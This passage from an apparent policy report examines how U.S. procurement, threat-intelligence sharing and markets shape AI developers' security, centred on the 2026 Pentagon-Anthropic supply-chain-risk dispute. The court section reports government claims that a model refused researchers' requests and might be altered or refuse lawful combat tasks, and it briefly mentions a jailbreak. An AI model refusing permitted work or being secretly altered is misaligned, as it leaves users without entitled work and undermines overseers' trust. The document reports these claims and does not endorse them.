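A government purchase encourages security only if developers expect the business to go to better-protected firms. Suppose federal business would bring a developer $100 million in profit, and good security raises its chance of winning that business from 20% to 80%. The security is then worth $60 million. If there is also a one-in-four chance that the government will exclude the developer for an unrelated reason, its chances fall to 15% without good security and 60% with it, and the security is worth only $45 million. If officials choose suppliers entirely on other grounds, security earns the developer nothing, no matter how much the government buys.

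In 2026 developers watched the Pentagon exclude Anthropic, which held high-level security approvals, over its terms of use.

### How the Pentagon excluded Anthropic

The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes a close relationship between Anthropic and the government before their dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 Claude received the highest federal cloud approvals for unclassified work. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

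In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude before it would add the model to GenAI.mil, its staff AI portal. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing, for which it argued Claude was not reliable enough, and on surveillance, where it argued existing law had not anticipated what AI would make possible. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.

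Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Agencies began cutting off access within hours. The memo justifying the designation is dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal decision on March 3. He relied on two laws, which Anthropic challenged in separate courts.

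| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | March 26: blocked the designation and the orders to agencies and contractors | April 8: left the designation in force during the case |
| Main ruling | August 27: designation and orders unlawful | September 25: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
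| Does the law require a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Position entering December 2026 | Designation struck down | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, made the government's case in the March memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed its red lines. He also cited the company's insistence on its terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". In court, the government dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use and argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version before delivering it.

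The D.C. Circuit accepted that the Pentagon's concern was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. A model that refuses to cooperate in combat could cost lives whatever its developer intended. The dissenting judge thought FASCSA, too, required malice. In its April ruling, quoted in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court had also been reluctant to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. It described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

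Anthropic argued that the government was punishing it for speaking publicly about AI safety, and Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco agreed. She found it undisputed that the company could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and that the Pentagon and outside cloud providers tested each new version first. The refusals came from the ordinary commercial version of Claude at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to resolve them. She also noted that on March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

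A military buyer has good reason to reject a tool that might refuse a lawful task, and Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor. There is much less evidence that Claude was a greater security risk than its competitors. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model, one whose workings outsiders cannot fully inspect. The difference was that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic.

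On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that until Anthropic wins, contractors that rely on its models for government work risk legal trouble and disruption (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026).

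### What other developers could conclude

Anthropic's security approvals did not protect its federal business. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon had not identified any supply-chain risk in the company before March 2026, despite vetting it at length.

Other developers would also struggle to tell what could have saved the business. Michael blamed the terms of use in a CNBC interview on November 20, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But the government had told Lin's court that it feared hidden changes to the model regardless of what the contract allowed. She took this as conceding that Anthropic could not have avoided the penalties by accepting the terms. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defense think tank RUSI, also reports that Trump had said in June that the company was no longer a national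 security threat.

This kind of uncertainty lowers the expected return on investments that take years to pay off. A developer might have to spend $30 million to become eligible for federal work that would bring in $15 million in profit a year for five years, before subtracting that cost. With no risk of exclusion, it would earn $75 million. If each year begins with a 10% chance that the government will exclude it for good, its expected profit falls to about $55 million, which still justifies the investment. At a 30% chance, expected profit falls to about $29 million, which is less than the cost of becoming eligible.

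No one knows how large the risk is, and it surely differs between companies. A developer that will accept any lawful use faces less risk than one that wants to limit what the military does with its models. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling leaves contractors in general less certain of their position. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, so it was not neutral.

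A smaller developer might not survive a dispute with the government like Anthropic's. According to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's actions, but the company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on November 19.

The case showed that the Pentagon will exclude a leading supplier even when replacing it is inconvenient. If the Pentagon made the same threat over poorly protected model weights, developers would have reason to believe it. The government has already acted once over a reported security flaw, though not as a buyer. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, partly because of a disputed jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). RUSI reports that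 Anthropic suspended access for all customers to comply.

### Other conditions in the same contracts

Federal AI contracts also set conditions on models' answers. Memorandum M-26-04, which the budget office issued on December 11, 2025, requires agencies to put two "unbiased AI" principles into their contracts for language models. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should not manipulate its answers to favor an ideology. Agencies had to update their purchasing procedures by March 11, 2026, and give users a way to report answers that violate these principles.

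The Energy Department's AI clause came from this memo. The Pentagon followed with its own guidance in October. MeriTalk reports that a contractor will have 15 business days to respond to a written notice that its model's answers appear to break the principles. Contracting officers may ask for documents about the model and, for riskier uses, information about its training, testing and safeguards. They may also adapt the sample contract language to each purchase, so two contractors could face different demands.

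National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued within days of the June executive order on frontier models, sets out a harsher penalty. According to Tillipman, it directs defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with firms that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memo's AI policies. This includes contracts on which the firm is only a subcontractor. A contractor notified of a single bad answer knows what to respond to, but it may not know what makes a pattern, or whether public criticism of the policies would count toward one.

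These conditions show how quickly purchasing terms can spread when an administration wants them. M-26-04 came out one week before Section 1513 became law. By October, Pentagon contracting officers had standard wording on ideological neutrality, while developers were still waiting for a published framework on protecting model weights. This is partly because security rules are technically harder to write. But a developer with limited staff for government work will deal first with the terms already in its contracts.

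### A threshold that developers cannot read

Tillipman objects that a developer has almost no protection at any stage when the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) applies the June order's classified benchmark for covered frontier models. The director can designate a model without a request from its developer. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", and the order gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A bidder that loses a contract could challenge the visible terms of the solicitation, but perhaps not the benchmark behind them.

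The government was already testing models more openly through the Commerce Department's AI testing center, which had completed more than 40 assessments under publicly announced agreements with developers. A week after Trump signed the order, Tillipman notes, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the center to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect.

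There are good reasons for secrecy, since developers could tune their models to published tests and attackers could learn from the methods. The NSA also knows more about foreign hackers than a civilian standards office does, and much of what it knows is classified.

Tillipman would make the standard public but keep the tests secret. She would have the Commerce Department's center publish a common method and accredit outside assessors to apply it, while the NSA would contribute details about threats in classified annexes. The public standard might cover any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help, and the annex would describe the networks used in the test. The same split would suit a standard for protecting model weights. A public rule could require that no single employee be able to copy the weights, and a classified annex could explain how foreign intelligence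 services recruit employees.

The risk in having two parts is that officials could publish a vague standard and put the decisive conditions in the annex. Someone outside the NSA with the right clearance would have to check that the two agree.

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposing that federally funded research centers run the tests is more cautious. It would keep the benchmark classified and leave the final decision to the NSA's director. The main problem it identifies is that the NSA both helps write the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside would catch a mistake that could delay a harmless model or let a dangerous one be released without safeguards. The memo estimates that the centers would need $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. Having the centers run the tests would make the results more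 reliable, but developers still could not see the threshold.

### Rules that favor established firms

Security rules cost small firms more in proportion to their sales. At the Pentagon's estimated prices, an outside CMMC assessment would cost a firm with $2 million in annual revenue about 1.8% of that revenue each year, and a firm with $200 million about 0.02%. An isolated network for model weights is also a largely fixed cost, so it would be a similar burden for a new AI developer.

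Unclear rules also favor firms that already know the officials. The June order lets developers and the government choose "trusted partners", companies that get early access to covered models, but it gives no criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists' memo compares this to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency founded in 2021. The collaborative never published clear membership criteria, so a small company could not find out what it had to do to qualify. The agency's own advisory committee later asked it to explain how companies could join. The first members were mostly large cloud and security companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, though this does not prove favoritism, since large providers also run many of the networks that need defending.

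RUSI argues that developers may agree to give the government early access even if they dislike the terms, because doing so can help them win contracts and keep rivals out. Without a common standard, each developer negotiates alone, and one that the government has just punished is in a poor position to refuse.

Exempting small firms from security rules would lower the barrier to entry, but a thief gains as much from a small company's powerful model as from a large company's. It would be safer to base the rules on a model's capabilities and help new firms pay for shared secure facilities.

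### Suppliers that agencies cannot easily replace

An agency that depends on one supplier cannot credibly threaten to drop it. If switching would cost the agency $50 million and it puts the risk from the supplier's weak security at $20 million, it will stay, and the supplier can work this out. If a second supplier is already authorized and in use, switching might cost only $10 million, which would make the threat credible.

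The Anthropic dispute gives evidence on both sides. Hegseth told the company in February that he had many other vendors to choose from, and the Pentagon began to replace Claude, but it allowed itself six months to do so. CNBC reported, according to Freedom Bunker, that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed. In April, according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the NSA and NASA began using Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding software flaws, while the Pentagon's FASCSA designation was in force. Michael said in May that the government was handling Mythos as a separate national security matter.

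Seventeen former national security officials also cited the Pentagon's interest in Mythos when they asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued that exclusion could deprive the government of access to advanced AI.

The Pentagon could exclude Anthropic because other developers sold comparable models and accepted the Pentagon's terms. If the complaint were about weak security, paying to keep a second supplier ready would help only when that supplier was better protected than the first.

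### Proposed safeguards

Most proposals would require the government to give its reasons before it excludes a company. The 17 former officials say that before making a designation, the government should identify a specific threat, assess its consequences, consider alternatives and record its reasons. They think the Pentagon decided first and found its reasons afterward. RUSI asks for published criteria and a way for companies to contest decisions. It contrasts the classified American threshold with the European Union's AI Act, which sets out publicly when the EU's AI Office may demand information from developers or test their models.

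American law contains some of these protections. Section 3252 requires a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and the Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record about which lesser measures the Pentagon had considered, and the government conceded procedural errors. Anthropic says Hegseth also did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required under FASCSA, but the D.C. Circuit still upheld the designation. Written procedures therefore help a company only as far as courts enforce them, and judges often defer to the government on national security.

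An appeal also has to come early enough to matter. The Pentagon's March letter gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal, but the exclusion took effect immediately. The two main court rulings came almost six and seven months later, after some customers had moved to other models. Officials could let a company respond before an exclusion takes effect. In an emergency, such as an intruder inside the company's network, they could suspend the service at once and hear the company within days.

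When an agency excludes a developer for failing a security requirement, it should also state in the notice what would end the exclusion. If it drops a developer because any researcher can copy the developer's weights to a laptop, the developer should know that it can compete again once an assessor confirms this is no longer possible.

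## Sharing threat intelligence with AI developers

A government can also help secure AI developers it buys nothing from by warning them about the people trying to break in. Threat intelligence is information about attackers' identities, aims and methods that helps defenders prepare. Intelligence agencies have some information that no company could gather itself, and developers see attacks on their own networks that no agency has noticed. Sharing this information costs much less than a large contract, but a warning only helps if it is detailed enough and reaches someone who can act on it in time.

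### Strategic, operational and tactical information

Mitch and colleagues use three levels of threat intelligence common in the security industry. The table illustrates them with an invented campaign against AI developers.

| Level | What the developer learns | Who can use it | Typical useful life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | A foreign intelligence service has made frontier model weights a priority target | Executives who set the security budget | Months or years |
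| Operational | Its officers pose as recruiters and send engineers infected files | Managers who design the defenses | Weeks or months |
| Tactical | The internet addresses behind this week's messages | Staff who monitor the network | Hours or days |

The government's advantage is greatest at the strategic level, because the best evidence of what a foreign service wants often comes from spying on it. Companies receive this intelligence mainly in briefings, many of them classified. The NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describe attackers' methods in joint advisories, such as one in October 2024 on how Iranian hackers guessed passwords to enter critical infrastructure. The government shares tactical details through automated feeds and public lists, including CISA's catalog of software flaws that attackers are known to have used.

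One industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that the government shares too much tactical data, which companies can often get themselves, and too few assessments that would help executives make decisions. For example, a developer can buy a list of malicious internet addresses from a security firm, but would struggle to buy a reliable assessment of how much the Chinese government wants to obtain its models.

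Developers also have intelligence to offer. OpenAI and Google have published reports on hackers' misuse of their models, and CSET notes that Microsoft works with OpenAI to monitor attacks. A developer that reports a failed break-in may give an agency its first evidence of a new campaign.

### How a warning reaches a developer

The National Intelligence Priorities Framework guides what American intelligence agencies collect. If threats to AI developers rank low in it, an agency might never look for evidence that, for example, a foreign service is sending fake job offers to engineers at AI companies. Mitch and colleagues recommend that the government review how the framework ranks these threats.

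An intelligence report based on intercepted communications is classified because it would reveal the interception. The agency can write a "tearline", a version without the sources and sensitive details. But if only five people abroad knew a certain fact, releasing it would show the foreign intelligence service where to look for the leak, so the agency may remove that too. The remaining text could be as vague as "foreign actors are targeting AI staff", which the developers had already assumed. CSET points out that when intelligence is too sensitive to share, agencies can still pass on what they have learned from protecting their own facilities.

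Briefing cleared employees on the full report avoids this problem but creates others. Google already handles classified information, but a younger company may have few cleared employees and no approved room for reading it. An agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor a company for a facility clearance, and the Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for one. After the briefing, a cleared employee is not allowed to tell an uncleared engineer what the email filter should block.

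In the process that Mitch and colleagues propose, the intelligence agency sends the tearline to one lead federal agency, which passes it to the developers' security teams. Suppose the tearline includes the web addresses that the fake recruiters use. One developer's staff search the email logs, find that two engineers opened the files, disconnect their laptops and reset the engineers' passwords. They also block the addresses and set up an isolated program for opening files from strangers.

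Blocking the attackers' addresses stops working when they register new ones, but isolating the program continues to protect the engineers. If the attackers change addresses every week and officials take three weeks to approve the tearline, the list of addresses is useless when it arrives, but the description of the method still helps. An agency that cannot release everything quickly should therefore release the method first.

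The developer then reports what it found. The other two companies also report, even if they found nothing, because their reports help analysts see how far the campaign has spread. The lead agency removes the companies' names, sends the results to the intelligence agency and gives more details to any company that the attackers reached. Legal review can hold up these reports, since a company that admits a break-in may worry about regulators, lawsuits and customers.

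### How sharing changes security spending

A warning can lead a developer to spend more on security by raising its estimate of the danger. In the earlier Gordon-Loeb example, the developer thinks an attack has a 20% chance of succeeding without extra security, and spends $174 million. Suppose a briefing convinces it that the true figure is 40%. Its optimal spending rises to about $266 million, which lowers the chance of a breach to 6.3%, from 8.9% at the old budget. The developer's spending and expected losses together fall by about $38 million, and other people's expected losses fall by $524 million. Reassuring intelligence would reduce spending, to only $108 million if the developer learned that the true figure was 10%.

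Sharing can also make each dollar of security spending more effective, because a security team that knows the attackers' methods can focus its defenses on them. Whether the developer then spends more or less depends on how much protection a dollar bought before. In the worked example, doubling that protection lowers the best level of spending, as it did with publicly funded research. But if a dollar had bought only a tenth as much protection, as it might against a very capable intelligence service, doubling it would raise the best level of spending from $207 million to $250 million. Intelligence about the strongest attackers is therefore more likely than tips about ordinary criminals to increase a developer's security budget.

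Companies may also spend less because they rely on each other's reports. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), Gordon, Loeb and William Lucyshyn model two firms that each share a portion of what they learn from their security spending, which helps protect the other firm. Each firm then spends less than it would without sharing. Security may rise or fall, depending on how one firm's information combines with the other's own efforts, but both firms are better off. However, each firm does even better if it uses the other's information and withholds its own, so firms need some reward or penalty to keep sharing.

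Two developers identical to the one in the worked example each want $174 million worth of protection. If they share threat intelligence, and half of what each spends also protects the other, each spends $116 million and gets the rest from its partner. The chance of a breach stays at 4.5%. Each developer saves $58 million, but the public gains nothing, because outsiders' expected losses don't change. If one developer stops sharing, its partner has to return to spending $174 million, while the one that stopped can cut its spending to $87 million. If both stop, each spends $174 million again.

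Esther Gal-Or and Anindya Ghose reached a more hopeful result in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (2005), using different assumptions. Their two firms compete on price, and customers buy more from a firm with better security. Sharing can damage a firm's reputation if details of a breach leak. In this model, sharing and security spending each increase the incentive for the other. Sharing is most valuable to large firms with similar products, and frontier developers fit that description well. But the result depends on better security increasing sales, and that link is weaker for AI developers because customers cannot see how well they guard their model weights.

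Both models concern information exchange between companies, and neither includes a government with information the companies could not obtain themselves. Companies cannot get intercepted messages by spending more on security, so a warning from an intelligence agency is less likely to replace a developer's own efforts. A developer could still reduce those efforts if it expected a warning before every attack, and agencies should not let it expect that.

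### Why companies leave information unused

Mitch and colleagues held 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity between January and March 2025. They report that government information is sometimes irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that companies are confused by the number of agencies they have to deal with. They cite only one industry interview and a 2015 Congressional Research Service report as evidence for this. The results of a larger survey are consistent with it. In 2019 the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, asked security staff at organizations that used threat intelligence where they mainly got it. At most 18% named a government program. Another 17% named an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), through which companies in one industry exchange intelligence, or a similar body.

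The Department of Homeland Security has the longest record of trying to share tactical data in bulk. Its Automated Indicator Sharing program, run by CISA, is a free service through which participants' computers exchange threat indicators such as malicious internet addresses. The department's inspector general reviewed the program's work in 2017 and 2018 and found that it had gained participants and data, but that the quality of the data had improved little. Few participants contributed anything of their own, and CISA was short of staff. A 2024 audit found that participation had fallen from 304 organizations in 2020 to 135 in 2022, while the number of indicators had dropped by 93%. The auditors linked the drop in data to a large federal contributor that had stopped sharing because of security concerns. They also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting and keeping participants.

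These figures measure activity, and nobody has measured how many attacks the program prevented. But when more than half the participants leave a free service, it probably wasn't worth their staff's time. A company might receive 10,000 suspicious addresses a day with no explanation of who uses them or how. If an analyst needed five minutes to check each one, the company would need more than 100 analysts. Mitch and colleagues warn that too much information can crowd out the few items that would help stop an attack.

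They recommend that the government first ask developers what they need, then name one lead agency to work with them. The Commerce Department's AI testing center is a candidate, though they think CISA or the NSA may be better suited to intelligence work. Officials could give clearances to vetted employees and write more tearlines, which are less classified or unclassified versions of intelligence reports. Officials should also check whether an existing platform would work before building a new one. Sharing intelligence should be easier with the few frontier developers than with hundreds of organizations.

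### The channels in December 2026

Companies have more agencies to deal with now than at the time of the interviews. The Commerce Department's center is the industry's main contact for testing models, according to Tillipman, but not for threats. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* reports that the center also leads a task force on models' national security risks, which had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The NSA has its own center for AI security, CISA has a program for working with companies on cyber defense, and the FBI runs a network called InfraGard. The Treasury Department added a clearinghouse in July.

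The government has not publicly launched its promised AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). The AI Action Plan of July 2025 assigned the task to Homeland Security, the national cyber director's office and the Commerce Department's AI testing center. In February 2026, Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, said the administration wanted to "get that relationship right" with industry, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) adds that he did not want to copy what companies already had. OODA Loop's *AI cybersecurity sharing hub under review as policy talks continue* noted that there was no launch date, and none has become public since. A separate organization at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida has used the name AI-ISAC since October 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *Artificial Intelligence Information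 Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

Developers may not need a new center. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, said in CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* that "phishing is still phishing" may turn out to be true even when attackers use AI. In that case, existing channels could carry most of the warnings. As a cheaper option, Mitch and colleagues suggest a special group for frontier developers inside the information technology industry's existing ISAC.

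The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, deals with the large number of software flaws that AI models can now find. President Trump's executive order of June 2 told the Treasury to form it within 30 days, and the White House announced its launch on July 14, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that it checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify then open a case on the platform CISA uses to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. Companies take part voluntarily.

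The White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, also declares a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries. Gold Eagle helps with this only indirectly, because a developer that learns of a flaw in its own software can repair it. Gold Eagle was not designed to tell a developer that a foreign service is trying to recruit its staff.

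*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts are skeptical even of the clearinghouse's main purpose. They consider the government's promises overblown but think it could help organizations decide what to fix first. A cybersecurity lawyer warns in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting flaws. Staying out may also carry a risk. *White House Launches "GOLD EAGLE" AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (Mondaq) says bank regulators may eventually want to see banks take part, or at least consider the information the clearinghouse provides.

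CISA has to support much of this work with a smaller staff, which fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025. In November 2026 Senate appropriators proposed more than $60 million to hire for critical positions, according to MeriTalk. At an assumed $200,000 per employee, $60 million would pay about 300 people for a year, less than a third of the number who left.

### Legal protection for companies that share

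The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats and defenses in the ways it allows. According to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), the act also requires the government to keep companies' proprietary information confidential, lets companies share information without losing attorney-client privilege, and gives competitors an antitrust exemption for such sharing. The act overrides conflicting state laws.

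The act was in force at the start of December 2026 under a September stopgap funding bill that extended it only until December 11. It first expired on September 30, 2025. Congress revived it in November, let it lapse again at the end of January, and restored it in early February, but did not renew it long-term. According to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), Senator Rand Paul has held up a longer renewal because he wants it to address free speech concerns.

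The House has voted to extend the act to 2035 in Section 1706 of its defense authorization bill. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* says the section would also add a definition of AI to the act and require the government to be able to share threat data in real time. This could meet part of Mitch and colleagues' recommendation that Congress clarify that the protections cover AI developers and AI-specific flaws. But Senate Democrats blocked debate on the Senate's defense bill in July, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future after the November elections uncertain.

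The lapses seem to have done little immediate damage. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* reports that the first one appears to have had a limited effect on sharing, though companies had to reconsider their legal risks, according to Data Protection Report's *CISA 2015 is reauthorized until January 2026* (2025). These short gaps are weak evidence of what a permanent expiry would do, because companies could expect Congress to restore the protections, and in February it did so retroactively. Without legal protection, a developer may be willing to send one warning but less willing to build a lasting exchange with its competitors.

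Other forums offer less legal protection than they once did. In July 2026 CISA announced new councils for companies that run critical infrastructure (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). The councils' charter omits the liability protection that participants had in an earlier body, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Anyone who wants to discuss an incident in the councils therefore depends more on the 2015 act.

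### Exchange among developers

Developers can warn each other without waiting for the government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the forum announced that its members had agreed to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. CSET suggests the forum could also act as a contact point for national security agencies, which would save each member some work. Developers that don't belong to the forum, such as xAI in 2025, would need another way to exchange information.

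Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun using the forum to exchange information about distillation, which means copying a model through its answers. Sharing is useful here because each developer sees only part of the activity. In February Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of under 700 per account, which could pass for a busy customer's use. If several developers compare payment details, network addresses and the wording of questions, they may recognize a pattern that none would notice alone. They can also warn each other when a distiller blocked by one developer moves to another.

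The 2015 act fits this exchange less well than reports of break-ins. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that solely violates consumer terms of service. A distiller who uses stolen credit cards and false names has probably done more than violate those terms, but a customer who only asks many questions may not have. The act also requires companies to remove personal information that they know is not directly related to the threat.

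Antitrust law also limits this sharing. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The 2015 act went further by exempting such sharing, but it does not permit competitors to exchange prices or customer lists, or to organize a boycott. A developer could therefore tell its rivals that certain network addresses belong to a distiller, but it should not send them its full list of Chinese customers or agree with them to refuse a company's business. It is safer for the forum's staff to pass on the technical details and for each developer to decide alone which accounts to close.

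### Attacks on the sharing platform

A platform that collects reports from every developer would be worth attacking. An intruder could learn which attack methods defenders have discovered and switch to others. Reports of past incidents might also reveal where a developer stores its weights or which of its systems still need repair. Gold Eagle presents a similar danger, because a list of unfixed flaws is useful to attackers as well as defenders.

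Intruders have gained access to government systems that hold information from companies. In December 2022 a hacker offered to sell the contact details of more than 80,000 members of InfraGard, the FBI's network for sharing information with companies. The hacker had joined by posing as the chief executive of a financial company. In January 2024 intruders entered a CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments. CISA found no evidence that the intruders had taken data, but it told the companies that they might have done so.

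A threat-sharing platform's operator can limit the damage from a breach by collecting less information. To warn other developers about job offers that carry malware, it needs a description of the files, but not the victim's name or network map. It can also delete records of flaws once they are fixed, and call a company before admitting anyone who claims to represent it. The most sensitive details may be safer shared in a conversation between two people who know each other than on any platform.

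### Access to intelligence as a reward

The government could encourage better security by sharing more threat intelligence with developers that meet a security standard. The NSA already offers defense contractors free threat intelligence and penetration tests, in which friendly hackers try to break in. A developer without Pentagon work may not be eligible for these services and would also struggle to find a sponsor for a facility clearance.

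Government testing is valuable because private firms cannot fully copy it. Some government teams use classified intelligence to imitate Chinese or Russian hackers. Government tests can also run longer. CISA's testers once spent eight months on a single federal agency, while Mitch and colleagues found that private tests typically last two to three months. But government testers are scarce, and CISA lost some of its testers in early 2025. Developers may also hesitate to let officials look for weaknesses that could lead to more scrutiny. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with "purple team" exercises, where testers work openly with the developer's security staff.

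The government could offer regular classified briefings, sponsorship for clearances, background checks on key employees and a place in the queue for testing to any developer whose network passed an outside test at SL3. Requiring good security before sharing secrets would make sense even if it created no incentive, since a company that cannot protect its own weights may not protect the government's information either. The reward would cost taxpayers little, and the developer could not buy it elsewhere.

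The value of a briefing to the developer might not be large enough to change much by itself. In the worked example, a briefing that doubled the developer's estimate of the danger was worth $38 million to the company. If only one briefing in four did so, each would be worth about $10 million before the developer knew its contents, plus whatever the developer saved when the news was reassuring. The partial increase in security spending would leave the developer $46 million worse off, so the government would also have to offer contracts or other benefits.

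The main objection is that the companies with the weakest security would go without the warnings they need most. Two developers might have equally dangerous models, but one has a 2% chance of a breach and the other a 10% chance. If a warning cuts either developer's risk by a quarter and a breach would cost outsiders $20 billion, warning the better-protected developer prevents $100 million in expected losses, while warning the other prevents $500 million. A thief who wants a powerful model will also tend to target the developer that knows less about the attack.

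The government can avoid most of this harm by warning every frontier developer of attacks aimed at it, along with the basic steps for stopping them, and reserving briefings, clearances and long tests for developers that meet the standard. A company that still lets researchers keep model weights on laptops does not need eight months of expert testing to find that problem, so it loses little by having to fix it first.

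Officials would also need a rule against cutting off threat warnings to a company during an unrelated dispute. After the Pentagon excluded Anthropic over its terms of use, foreign intelligence services had at least as much reason to want its models as before.

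## Customers, insurers, investors and auditors

Government agencies supply less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, so its private customers should have far more influence over how well it guards its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If sales stayed at that level for a year, a price increase of less than 0.25% would cover the $153 million that the developer in the worked example needs. Customers would pay the increase only if they could see the better protection and valued it.

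| | What they can observe | How they reward or punish | What limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Audit reports, certificates, answers to questionnaires | Sales and contract terms | They care mainly about their own data |
| Insurers | Application forms, outside scans, past claims | Premiums, exclusions, refusal of cover | Policies rarely cover the value of stolen weights |
| Investors | Company disclosures and news | Share price and access to capital | They respond to lost profit, not to harm to strangers |
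| Auditors | Internal records and systems | A good or bad report | The developer usually chooses and pays them |

### What business customers ask for

A large company that wants to buy access to a model usually sends the seller a security questionnaire and asks for a SOC 2 report, which FedRAMP accepts for its entry-level certificate. An accounting firm tests a sample of the seller's stated controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, of which only the security criteria are mandatory. For example, if the seller claims to close departing employees' accounts within a day, the auditor might pick 25 of the year's 400 departures and check the dates.

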